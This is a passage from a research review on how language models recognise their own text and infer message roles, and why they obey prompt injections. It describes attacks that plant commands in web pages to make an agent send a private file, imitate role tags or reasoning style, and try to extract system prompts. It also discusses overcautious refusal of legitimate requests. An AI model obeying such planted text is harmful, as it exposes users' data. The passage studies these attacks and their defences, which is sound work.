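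A network can hold far more information about authorship than its answers show. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over each news summary of one or two sentences and trained a linear probe on the averages. Given one summary by the model and one by a BBC journalist, the probe would correctly pick out the model's about 99% of the time, even if the network had not seen the article. But the probe learned from labelled examples, and it only had to distinguish one model's text from that of human journalists.

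Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, tried to turn such implicit information into explicit answers. Their three models, each with about eight billion parameters, were right less than half the time on average when judging single texts. For each model, they recorded final-layer activations for texts by the model and texts by another author, and extracted the 64 main directions of each set. A new text with activation vector $h$ then receives two scores,

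$$E_s = \lVert V_s^\top h\rVert, \qquad E_o = \lVert V_o^\top h\rVert,$$

where $V_s$ holds the directions for the model's own texts and $V_o$ those for the other author's. The method attributes the text to whichever side scores higher, then pushes $h$ towards the token for that answer. Average accuracy rose from 39% to 83% in Qwen3-8B, from 49% to 66% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 49% to 88% in a DeepSeek model.

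The experiment shows that the final layer contains usable information about authorship, though how much depends on the other author. With the method, Qwen scored 99.5% against human text, 94% against ChatGPT's and 66% against Llama's. Zhou and colleagues go too far in describing the method as awakening an awareness that the models already had, because a classifier fitted to labelled texts makes the decision and the push then determines the answer.

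Fine-tuning is better evidence that a model can learn to use such information itself. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models on about a hundred examples of one test, and the models generally became more accurate on the other tests too.

### Which characters claim which texts

The model answered as the Assistant in all of these experiments, but Asvin G. also tested other characters. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The same model then took on each of those personas and the default Assistant, making 23 judges, and judged whether it had written the summaries. Each entry in the resulting matrix is the average probability that a judge answers "Me" rather than "Someone else".

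| Judge | Writer | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Assistant | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Assistant | librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | pirate | 0.05 |
| pirate | dragon | 0.97 |
| dragon | pirate | 0.30 |

Each persona claimed its own summaries more strongly than any other judge did, with an average probability of 0.78. The personas also formed two groups, one close to the Assistant and one of more colourful characters, and judges rarely claimed text from the other group.

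The Assistant's own verdicts follow a simple pattern. The farther a persona's average activations lie from the Assistant's, the less the Assistant claims its text, with a correlation of −0.88 across the 22 personas. Verdicts also follow a difference in entropy,

$$H(t_p \mid \text{Assistant}) - H(t_p \mid p),$$

where $t_p$ is a text by persona $p$, and $H(t_p \mid c)$ is the network's average entropy when it reads that text as character $c$. Here the correlation is −0.81. A pirate's summary is much harder to predict for the Assistant than for the pirate, and the Assistant disclaims it.

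One might expect a dragon judging a pirate's text to compare its own uncertainty with the pirate's. For distinctive judges, that comparison predicts the verdicts poorly. A better predictor compares the judge $e$ with the Assistant on the text of writer $g$:

$$H(t_g \mid \text{Assistant}) - H(t_g \mid e).$$

The dragon tends to claim a text as its own if it finds the text easier to predict than the Assistant would, whoever wrote it. G. tried the Assistant and the 22 other personas as the reference for this comparison. The Assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, but it worked badly for judges that resembled it. G. found no reference that worked as well when the Assistant itself was the judge.

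G. suggests that the network performs something like a likelihood-ratio test, a standard way of choosing between two explanations of the same data. The explanations here are "I wrote this" and "the Assistant wrote this", and the test statistic for a text $x$ is

$$\log q_e(x) - \log q_{\text{Asst}}(x),$$

where $q_e(x)$ is the probability the network gives the text when it speaks as $e$. If a summary is ten times as probable for the dragon as for the Assistant, the statistic is about 2.3, which favours "Me". The Assistant could serve as the alternative because a persona prompt moves the network away from its default state. The default remains within reach, while nothing in the input describes the pirate.

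This is still a hypothesis. For these judges, G. measured entropy, but the hypothesised test would use the probability of the actual words. A rule based on these entropy measures made predictions that correlated at only 0.47 with the verdicts of judges left out of the fit. Most importantly, nobody has altered the supposed comparison to see whether the verdict changes, and the evidence comes from one model.

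### Is recognition only low surprise?

Predictability alone does not explain which text a model claims as its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, models had lower entropy on their own answers than on other models' answers, so entropy could help them recognise their own text. The clearest evidence that predictability is not enough comes from famous texts. Llama-3.1-70B has very low entropy on Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, yet the probability that it claims them is near zero.

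Other results also count against the simple account. Llama-3-8B-Instruct found its own texts less surprising than people's, but its pairwise verdicts correlated only weakly with surprise (0.16 at most). In most comparisons, it would have done better by relying on surprise alone. Surprise is also an unreliable clue. In the experiment by Ardoin and colleagues, it separated Llama-3.1-8B's summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the model was given the article, but no better than chance when it was not. The probe on the activations worked in both conditions.

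Relative surprise explains famous texts somewhat better. The opening of the Declaration is about equally easy to predict for a pirate, a librarian and the Assistant, so its predictability is little evidence that any of them wrote it. This explains why the model doesn't claim the text despite its low entropy, but not why it denies authorship so firmly, since equal likelihoods are not evidence against authorship either. The model has probably also learned who wrote the text. G. found signs that Llama recognises famous authors partly through the same mechanisms it uses to recognise itself.

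Entropy has some causal influence on whether the model answers "Me". G. steered the first 29 of Llama's 80 layers along a direction for entropy, which moved the probability of "Me" between about 0.05 and 0.99 for both the model's own summaries and human ones. But most of the effect came from steering the tokens before the summary. When G. steered only the summary's tokens, steering in either direction made the model stop answering "Me" for its own summaries, and neither direction made it start doing so for human ones. Making a text seem more predictable is therefore not enough to make the model answer "Me". The direction may mainly change how likely the model is to give that answer for any text.

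Lindsey proposes another mechanism, in which a model compares a text with its own earlier intentions. This could work within a single conversation, but if the text returns in a new one, the model no longer has the activations that held those intentions.

### A network, a character or a style

Llama-3.1-70B does not reliably recognise text from its own network. It denied writing the pirate's summaries, which came from the same weights, and was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries as it was about its own. Texts produced by identical weights can also be told apart. Ardoin and colleagues ran two copies of Llama-3.1-8B with a different random direction added to each, and a classifier could almost always tell which copy had written a text.

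Character matters more, because the persona in the system prompt determines what the model counts as "me". But the Assistant claims the librarian's text as readily as its own, so the model is recognising a style that would suit the character it is playing, rather than that exact character. In ordinary use that character is the Assistant, which is why the model distinguishes its own text well from people's writing but poorly from other chatbots'.

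Some larger models can recognise a narrower style. Claude Opus 4.1 distinguishes its answers from those of equally rated chat models, even when it sees only one text. Recognising the style still does not require a sense of having written the text. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's texts as its own, and the effect carried over to other test designs. A model can apparently learn to identify another model's style as its own in much the same way as it identifies its actual style.

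This makes style an unreliable way for an agent to tell whether it wrote a file. It would probably fail to recognise notes it had written under a very different system prompt, and it might mistake someone else's notes for its own if they sounded enough like the Assistant.

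## How does a model decide which role a passage belongs to?

Language models infer a passage's role from its tags, its writing style, its position in the input, and any wording that resembles a tag. A passage's correct role, unlike its author, can be determined from the input alone, because it is the role named in the latest real tag. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that identifies roles this way without error. Yet far larger models often rely on the other cues, and in the open models that researchers have probed for this, style usually outweighs the tags.

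### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues trained their probes on identical text in different tags so that the probes would learn the tags rather than the style. They took 250 passages of up to 1,024 tokens from non-dialogue pretraining text and made five copies of each, one in each role's tags.

Ye and colleagues controlled separately for position. In many reasoning models, an assistant message contains reasoning before the reply, so a passage in the reply would come later in the input than the same passage in a user message. They therefore put random filler text in the reasoning block and matching filler at the start of the other copies. They did not train on activations from the filler or the tags.

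For each layer, they then trained a linear probe to predict the role from one token's activations $h_t$:

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r^\top h_t + b_r}}{\sum_s e^{w_s^\top h_t + b_s}}.$$

Here $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the weights and offset that the probe learns for role $r$, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and name the others Userness, Toolness and so on. A CoTness of 85% means that, by the probe's measure, a token's activations closely resemble those of neutral text inside reasoning tags. The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which were not in its training data.

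### The same conversation with different tags

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation between a user and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. They scored every token at the network's middle layer, once with the correct tags, once with no tags, and once with the whole conversation inside user tags.

| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
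| Model's reasoning, reasoning score | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's replies, assistant score | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User's messages, user score | 74% | 75% | 82% |

In the last version, the reasoning had an average user score of only 2%, even though it was inside a user message. The middle column is also surprising, because the probes had learned only the effects of tags and this version had none. Ye and colleagues conclude that being tagged as reasoning and sounding like reasoning activate the same feature in the network rather than separate ones, and that style activates it more strongly. They use the term "role confusion" for cases where the network treats a text as belonging to a role other than its tagged one.

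The next test used four open models and 200 conversations. The user messages came from public chat collections, and each model wrote its own replies. Wrapping a whole conversation in tool tags imitated what an agent receives when a web page contains text that sounds like a user wrote it.

| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
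| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

All the figures are for the users' messages. The models' own replies changed even less, with assistant scores of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. The tags had some effect in every model, but style had a much larger effect from the early layers onward.

### Which features of the text matter

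To find out what makes text resemble reasoning, Ye and colleagues had another model write fake reasoning in gpt-oss-20b's style and placed it in user messages. Its average reasoning score was 79%. Turning its clipped fragments into standard sentences lowered the score to 42%. Replacing only the phrase "The user" lowered it to 65%, and replacing "we" and "us" lowered it to 75%. Removing all the stylistic markers lowered it to 20%, although the argument was the same.

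Even a missing space can affect the reasoning score. In gpt-oss-20b's format, reasoning starts directly after a tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is a different token from "The" in the middle of a text. Only the version without the space strongly raised the score.

A plain statement about a passage's source can also affect which role the model assigns to it. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages, surrounded by one of 212 templates. Some templates said that the text came from the user, and others imitated the tags of other chat models. Templates that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. The command's style cannot explain these differences, since its wording never changed.

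### Position and other shortcuts

Position was the strongest cue that Ye and colleagues found for system text. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's usual system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. The untagged chat text at the start had system scores close to 100%, and scores fell almost steadily with distance. The real system prompt averaged about 5%. When the system prompt came first instead, system scores still dropped quickly with position. This is probably because system messages normally open the input, so position predicts the role well in training. Ye and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-20b, and they note that developers train models on system prompts in very different ways.

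Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already found that models' behaviour relied on position as a shortcut for telling roles apart. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless examples in which the system message sets a task and the user message could be read either as material for that task or as a separate request. In one example, the system message asks whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", to which the correct reply is "Hypothetical". After training, the model was much better at ignoring user messages that tried to override the system message, although its training had included no such attempts.

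The model had not learned to use the tags and relied partly on the type of task instead. It obeyed a user's request for a grammar check, probably because similar tasks had appeared as system instructions in training. Swapping the contents of the system and user messages left its output largely unchanged. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem, but the model still often failed when other text came before its system instruction. In one test, the system message asked the model to check for a password, and the model always resisted the user's attempt to make it say something else. Its success rate fell below 50% when general advice such as "You are an AI assistant" was added before the password instruction.

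To separate the effects of distance and meaning, Wang and colleagues inserted blank tokens instead of advice. In another version, they changed only the position numbers the network uses to locate each token. In both cases, the farther the password instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as privileged. Apparently the model gave special status to whatever came first and treated all later instructions alike.

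Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining is the cause. Pretraining text contains few role tags, so networks may develop only weak mechanisms for using them, although the networks are good at marking the first tokens of a text. Training the tags' embeddings helped little. Leaving a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system and user messages, which marks every token rather than just the boundary, helped more. With the gap, Llama resisted 62% of one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, up from 33%, and Gemma-2-9B resisted 92%, up from 70%. On an easier set, however, Llama's rate fell from 90% to 85%.

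Training against attacks can even make a model less sensitive to role. Wang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ignore its restrictions, both before and after fine-tuning it on data meant to teach it the ranking of roles. Before the fine-tuning, it refused 100% of the time when the instruction came from the user and 74% when it came from the system message, which had the authority to lift the restrictions. Afterwards, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The model had apparently learned to recognise a suspicious sentence regardless of which role it came from.

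### Real tags and imitations

Edelman and colleagues explain why training may replace one unreliable cue with another. They trained small transformers on artificial conversations in which user and tool messages used different mixtures of tokens. Most of the pretraining text had no markers between messages, and the rest had markers made of ordinary text, which anyone could type. Real tags appeared only later in training, and at that stage the models still inferred roles from content. When the researchers added messages whose content didn't match their tags, the models switched to relying on markers, but they treated typed imitations like real tags.

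Their two-layer construction shows how this can happen. In simplified form, the network computes a score

$$z = (1-w)\,C + w\,r,$$

and treats the previous message as a user message if $z$ is positive and as a tool message if it is negative. $C$ measures whether the words are more typical of user or tool messages, $r$ is +1 or −1 depending on the role named after the latest marker, and $w$ sets how much the marker counts. Another setting, $\eta$, determines whether imitation markers count too. Messages with misleading content favour a larger $w$. But if the training data contains no imitation markers, $\eta$ has no effect on any output, so training cannot favour the right value. The construction gives three possible rules.

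| Cue the network uses | Ordinary message | Misleading content | Imitation tags | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| Any marker, real or typed | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| Real tags only | correct | correct | correct | correct |

Edelman and colleagues found similar behaviour in Qwen3.5-27B when they asked it whether a passage came from a tool. Before any extra training, it answered wrongly every time the passage contained misleading content or imitations of Qwen's own tags. After training on misleading content, it was fully accurate on new examples of that kind but still wrong on every example with imitation tags. Training on imitation tags had the reverse effect.

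Commercial models also differ in the cues they follow. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation tags around random web text did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. The results depended on how the researchers phrased the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models. But they show that the balance found in the first four open models doesn't hold for every model, and that style is not always the dominant cue.

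### Does the probe show what the model takes the text to be?

A high user score does not prove that the model treats a passage as the user's words. Training a probe on identical texts under different role tags stops it from learning style, but it can still respond to style because nothing in training taught it to ignore style. The overlap between the effects of style and tags is unlikely to be an accident, since each style raised the score of its own role. Still, the feature they share might not represent a role. Reasoning tags may lead the model to predict clipped, exploratory text, and text in that style would have the same effect. The probe could then be measuring what kind of text the model predicts next.

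The scores can also hide information about the tags. In an invented example with only two roles, a user's style might add 5 to the log-odds of "user" over "tool", while the tag adds or subtracts 2. The user score would then be 99.9% in user tags and 95.3% in tool tags. The tag would look almost irrelevant, even though it changed the odds by a factor of about 55, and later layers could use that difference. The probes' success on neutral text shows that the model's activations do contain information about the tags, so Ye and colleagues' claim that the boundary "does not exist in latent space" is too strong. A better test, which none of the studies discussed here reports, would train a probe on texts whose style and tags vary independently and check whether it can recover the tag.

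Like other linear probes, these could also miss a role that the network stores non-linearly or at other tokens. For example, in the construction by Edelman and colleagues, the network retrieves the role from the tag when needed and does not copy it to every word of the message. The mark that Li and colleagues found on Assistant messages is evidence that some models keep a usable signal from the tags, but they used neutral text, whose style did not conflict with the tags.

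The scores help predict behaviour. In 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, Ye and colleagues used the ratio of system to user scores to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow. This prediction had an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while one based on token counts had an AUC of 0.59. The scores also correlate with whether attacks succeed. But Ye and colleagues changed the text rather than the activations, so something else in the text could have affected both the scores and the behaviour.

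How accurately a direction predicts a model's behavior is a poor guide to whether it influences that behavior. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used three standard methods to find directions in Llama-3.1-8B that predict whether it will follow the system message or the user. At their best layers, the methods were 81% to 97% accurate, but they found very different directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30. In a steering test on four kinds of conflict, the direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance with the system message only from 13% to 16%, while an average of four less general probes raised it to 53%.

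Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied a related distinction, whether a sentence inside a user message is an instruction or only material to work on. "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" but not after "Summarize this note". Their probes for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUC of 0.92 even when formatting pointed to the wrong answer. They then took activations $h$ from one prompt and $h^D$ from another that called for a different tool, and exchanged only the part along the direction $d$ that separates instructions from data:

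$$h' = h + d\,d^\top(h^D - h).$$

The exchange never changed the model's choice of tool in layers 8 to 16, but changed it in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22. Yu and colleagues conclude that a role can be readable in a network before an edit along that direction has much effect. The result in the later layers is harder to interpret because both prompts contained genuine instructions, so the exchange should have carried little information about role. The direction probably also reflects which tool the model is about to choose.

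Edelman and colleagues provide the strongest support for Ye and colleagues' reading of the probes. They asked Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B where parts of a tool message had come from, and the models gave the wrong source only for injected text that also fooled them in practice. The researchers also trained new probes on whole conversations made of random tokens, and these caught more than 99% of successful injections without a false alarm. So the models' answers, actions and activations largely agree. But the answers are fragile, because when the injected text included an instruction to attribute everything to a tool, Gemma almost always did so, while the probe still detected the injection.

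The original probes were less reliable than the new ones. Edelman and colleagues rebuilt them in more than 100 versions for each model, and the best still performed clearly worse. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the method to other Qwen and Gemma models as an exploratory signal of prompt injection, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.82. Ye and colleagues probed models of about 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their longer write-up says that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually well, while many models represent reasoning less distinctly. For the largest commercial models, these studies offer only behavioural evidence.

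### Tags still affect behaviour

Role tags can affect which instructions a model follows. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested models with two conflicting instructions in one user message, then with one of the two moved to the system message. Gemma-4-31B followed the moved instruction 45 percentage points more often and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more often, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often. So gpt-oss-20b does respond to the system role when the system message is in its usual place, even though a system tag in the middle of a conversation barely affected its system score.

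Moving an instruction also puts the two instructions in separate messages, which can itself change which one a model follows. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied how they presented them to 14 open models. When two instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When each had its own message, this fell to between 23% and 63%. Separating the instructions might therefore be enough to explain the drop in Llama, but it cannot easily explain the gains in Gemma and gpt-oss, because it would normally make models less likely to follow the first instruction.

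Laddha and colleagues also compared a policy in a real system message with the same policy in a user message at the start of the conversation, labeled as coming from the operator. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to write a file, every model did worse with the real system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Obedience doesn't follow directly from either tags or position. The Qwen 3 models tended to follow the later of two messages, although the probes for gpt-oss-20b score early text as most like system text. No one has yet measured role scores and all these effects in the same models.

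### What roles are for

Ye and colleagues argue that roles exist to separate competing training objectives. Reasoning benefits from exploration and dead ends, whereas an answer should be clear and concise. If both were in one message, rewarding short answers would also discourage exploration. With separate roles, developers can reward each differently. Separating user messages from assistant messages likewise lets developers train a model to understand user messages and produce assistant messages, and separating user messages from tool messages distinguishes instructions from data.

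This explains what roles are useful for, but developers added them piecemeal. As a result, a single label now has to indicate how far to trust a text, whether it may be hostile, whose character it expresses and how polished it should be. Texts with the same label can differ in these respects. For example, a calculator's output and a stranger's web page both arrive as tool text, but only the web page is likely to contain an attack.

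Ye and colleagues use the theory to propose two new roles, but they tested neither. The first is for planning. Coding agents often write a plan and then abandon it, and the researchers suspect that this happens because the plan is stored as tool text, which models learn to treat as temporary. A planning role might teach models to keep to their plans. The second is for self-evaluation, since training the Assistant to continue its own text coherently may make it less critical of that text. A new role would need training examples in which its tags and its usual style do not match, or the model could learn to recognise plans and evaluations by their style instead of their tags.

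## Why do models obey instructions that come from a web page or file?

A model may obey a command on a web page because it represents the command much as it would a request from the user. This is the best-supported explanation for the open models that researchers have examined, but it doesn't cover every failure. A model may also identify where a command came from and still obey it. Some of the resistance to such commands in newer models may come from exposure to known attacks.

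An agent that summarises a web page has to read every sentence on it, including any addressed to the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will fetch, such as a page, a file or an email, and the instructions reach the model as part of a tool result. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the chat and imitates a source with more authority than a user has. Some jailbreaks work this way, but others don't imitate another role.

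The damage depends on what the agent can do. Ye and colleagues cite research in which an email invitation let attackers locate a person, steal data and turn on a boiler.

### The rules on outside instructions

Labs train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction applies when several conflict. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has the model first collect candidate instructions from the Spec itself and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. The model then drops any candidates that conflict with a higher-ranked instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. Commands in tool results are normally not candidates, because tool messages have no authority of their own. Lower-ranked text should also not affect how the model interprets higher-ranked rules, so a moral argument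 on a web page should not weaken a rule.

Mowshowitz says the October 2026 version leaves this ranking fundamentally unchanged. That version does list manipulation by third parties as a separate main risk, whereas the 2025 version mentioned it only as one way a model could end up with the wrong goal.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, sets a similar rule but does so by naming three kinds of "principals" whose instructions count: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Documents, search results and tool results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider their presence when deciding what its principals would want. The rule also applies between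 copies of Claude. When one Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, and the reports they send back are conversational inputs.

A source can be credible without having authority over the model. Anthropic says that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of an unreliable website, but should not treat instructions from either as orders. If a museum's page lists a closing time, the agent should normally use it. If the page contains an instruction to send the user's address book, the agent should not follow it, however reliable the museum is about its opening hours.

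Delegation makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following the instructions in its readme file. The agent has to obey the file, but only in steps that serve the installation. A line telling it to download a library is probably fine, but one telling it to upload the user's passwords is not. Both lines have the same role and the same author, so even an agent that tracked sources perfectly would need to work out how much authority the user meant to delegate. Users of agents also leave many details open. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says models in such settings are expected to fill in these details themselves. This makes a planted step more likely to pass for a sensible one.

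Misjudging the source of an instruction is dangerous mainly when it gives someone a power they did not already have. For example, Anthropic tells Claude to be wary when text in a user's message claims to come from the operator and tries to unlock behaviour that is normally off. If the text instead asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would do that for a user anyway.

### Three explanations for the failures

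A model that obeys a command planted in a web page or file may have misidentified it as the user's. Or it may have identified the command as coming from a tool but failed to give it lower priority than the user's instructions. A third possibility is that the model has no general defence against planted commands and resists some only because they resemble examples from its training.

These explanations predict different results if researchers look inside the network and vary one thing at a time.

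| Explanation | Network's state at the command | If the command seems less like the user's | If the attack is of an unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misperceives the source | resembles user text | it obeys less | no change |
| The model perceives the source but does not apply the ranking | resembles tool text | little change | no change |
| The model resists only familiar attacks | could resemble either | little change | it obeys more |

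More than one explanation can hold for the same model. A model might usually misclassify planted commands as the user's, yet still refuse those that resemble attacks from its training. The explanations call for different remedies: a clearer signal of where text comes from, better training in how to use that signal, or training on a wider range of attacks.

Ye and colleagues, following an argument by Wang and colleagues, describe successful resistance as either role perception or attack memorisation. They leave out the possibility that a capable model could refuse a planted command because the action does nothing for the task. For example, an agent asked for a summary has no reason to upload a file, whoever suggests it. This judgement could work on attacks the model had never seen, without the model identifying where the command came from. It would fail where the planted command fits the task,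 as a false step in a readme file might.

### Evidence that models mistake the source

The strongest evidence for misperception comes from an experiment in which Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages. On each page they had planted the same command, which told the agent to send a private file to an outside server. They varied the text around the command, and some versions attributed it to the user. For each attempt, the researchers compared whether the agent sent the file with the command's average user score, which measures how much the command resembled user text according to their role probes.

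Over 1,000 attempts using the same command, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Success rose almost steadily in between. The score is available before the agent writes anything, so it isn't a by-product of the agent's decision to comply.

Higher scores predicted more success even among attempts that all attributed the command to the user, and the relation held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that the text assigned to itself. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that agents obey whenever the surrounding text attributes the command to the user and the score merely detects that attribution. In a related test, models also complied with text that imitated their own reasoning style, and removing the style while keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to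 10%.

The scores leave much of the agent's behavior unexplained. In the highest group, the agent still failed to send the file in 30% of attempts, even though the probe scored the command as similar to one from the user. The agent may have treated the request as suspicious or irrelevant, or may not have completed the upload.

### Does prediction show causation?

The relation between user score and obedience is what one would expect if role confusion made the agent obey, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Let $U$ be the command's user score. The experiment estimates

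$$P(\text{obey} \mid U = u),$$

the chance of obedience among attempts that happened to have score $u$. The causal claim concerns

$$P(\text{obey} \mid \mathrm{do}(U = u)),$$

the chance of obedience if researchers set the score to $u$ themselves and left everything else alone. The two can differ because the surrounding text may affect obedience by other routes. It may make the command easier to notice on a crowded page, for example, or make it seem more urgent.

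The text may also persuade the agent. If a page states that the user has approved an action, an agent could correctly represent that statement as part of a web page and still believe it, much as an employee might believe a forged note from a manager while knowing that a stranger delivered it. Ye and colleagues take the raised user score as evidence against this explanation, since the claim moved the command's activations towards those of text in real user tags. But an agent that believed the claim might represent the command as something the user wants, and the probe could respond to that. A persuaded agent would need to be less trusting of what web pages say about the user, whereas an agent that mistook the page's text for the user's would need a better sense of where text comes from.

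Changing the activations directly would be a better test. Researchers could keep the page and the command fixed, move the command's activations along the direction that separates user from tool text, and check whether the agent obeyed more or less often. They would also need to try shifts of the same size in random directions, and to check that the agent still followed its real user. The result is uncertain, because steering along the most predictive direction in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' test barely changed which instruction Llama followed.

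Edelman and colleagues found that models' answers about a passage's source match whether they obey it, which makes a causal link more likely. This evidence is also only a correlation, but it does not depend on a probe.

### Evidence from behaviour

Behavioural studies show that models often fail to apply the ranking, even with no attacker involved. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as two incompatible formatting demands, and checked whether the models followed the one with priority. The models were inconsistent even in these simple conflicts, and they favoured certain kinds of demand regardless of their source.

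This fits the first two explanations about equally well, since a preference for one format could determine which message the model follows whether or not it can tell the two apart. The conflicts were also between system and user messages, which may both contain legitimate instructions. A model could enforce that boundary poorly and still be less likely to follow commands from web pages.

*Control Illusion* also found that appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than the difference between system and user roles did. This is hard to attribute to role confusion alone, because an instruction presented as expert advice isn't disguised as coming from another role. Models probably learned from human writing that people defer to experts and superiors, and this tendency may compete with the ranking of roles that developers add later. The finding gives some support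 to the second explanation, in which a model identifies the role correctly but gives other factors more weight.

The evidence for the third explanation comes mostly from comparing models' results on fixed tests with their results against determined attackers. Ye and colleagues report that human testers and adaptive attacks, which change in response to a model's defences, routinely succeed close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. They also cite work showing that models detect injections by shallow cues such as particular words. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 came to refuse a suspicious sentence even from the system message, which was entitled to give it.

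Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist such instructions by memorisation. Models do better on benchmarks than against human testers, which shows that their resistance doesn't carry over to attacks designed for a specific model. The gap doesn't show why, because a determined attacker will look for any weakness, including confusion about roles or too much deference to experts.

Their argument about the drawbacks of memorisation is stronger. A model that protects files by distrusting every request to upload one must also distrust its user's requests, because it has no other way to tell them from a stranger's. It may then refuse legitimate work. More seriously, the model decides what the agent may do, based on which actions look dangerous, when the people with authority should decide. Some such caution is desirable, since users can also make harmful or mistaken requests. But if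 it is the main defence, making the model safer from strangers also makes it less useful to its user.

### Marking the source in the text

The easiest defences to add leave the network unchanged and mark the source of text more clearly in its input. Hines and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft call their version spotlighting. The harness transforms all outside text before the model receives it, for example by putting an unusual character between the words, and the system message includes the rule that text in this form is never an instruction. Because the mark recurs throughout the passage, the model does not have to rely on a role tag that appeared once at the start, perhaps thousands of tokens back.

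In tests on GPT models, spotlighting reduced the success rate of indirect injections from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. The method assumes that the model will notice the mark on outside text, connect it with the rule against obeying that text, and follow the rule even when the text sounds like a user's request. The results show that the models could do this for the attacks tested, but the study did not examine whether the marked text still resembled a user's request inside the network.

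The mark must also be hard to imitate. An attacker who knows the mark can try to write text that appears to end the marked passage, so it is safer for the harness to choose a new mark at random each time.

### Giving each role its own embedding

A standard network looks up the same embedding for a word whether it comes from the user or from a web page, and has to work out the difference from context. Some researchers change this at the first step. In the instructional segment embeddings of Wu and colleagues (2024), the network receives

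$$e_t = E[x_t] + S[r_t],$$

where $E[x_t]$ is the usual embedding of token $x_t$, and $S[r_t]$ is a learned vector for its role $r_t$. The harness sets the role, so nothing an attacker writes can change that part of the input. Wu and colleagues reported average gains in accuracy under attack of up to 15.75% and 18.68% on two sets of tests, and an improvement of up to 4.1% on a measure of ordinary instruction following.

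Zverev and colleagues (2025) use a rotation instead in *ASIDE*. Instruction tokens keep their normal embeddings, and data tokens receive

$$e_t = R\,E[x_t],$$

where $R$ turns the vector by 90 degrees. With two dimensions, an embedding $(a, b)$ would become $(-b, a)$. The two are at right angles, since $a(-b) + ba = 0$, and equally long. Every word therefore has one form as an instruction and another as data, and the method adds no parameters. After ordinary instruction tuning, models with this change separated instructions from data much better without losing performance. They were also more robust on injection benchmarks, even though Zverev and colleagues had not trained them against attacks.

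Both methods are based on the assumption that models misidentify sources because the signal from the tags is too weak or too far away. If so, a signal on every token should help, and the gains suggest that it does. But a network may not use even a perfectly reliable signal. Style and role nearly always agree in ordinary training data, so a network can keep using style without penalty. Edelman and colleagues' small models used style instead of tags until some messages had misleading content. A role embedding may therefore need training examples in which tool text sounds like a user and the correct response is to ignore its commands.

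The stage of training at which developers add role embeddings also matters. A network that first sees them in post-training has already spent most of its training inferring who is speaking from style. Adding them in pretraining might establish them more firmly, but most pretraining text has no roles to mark.

### Training on conflicts between roles

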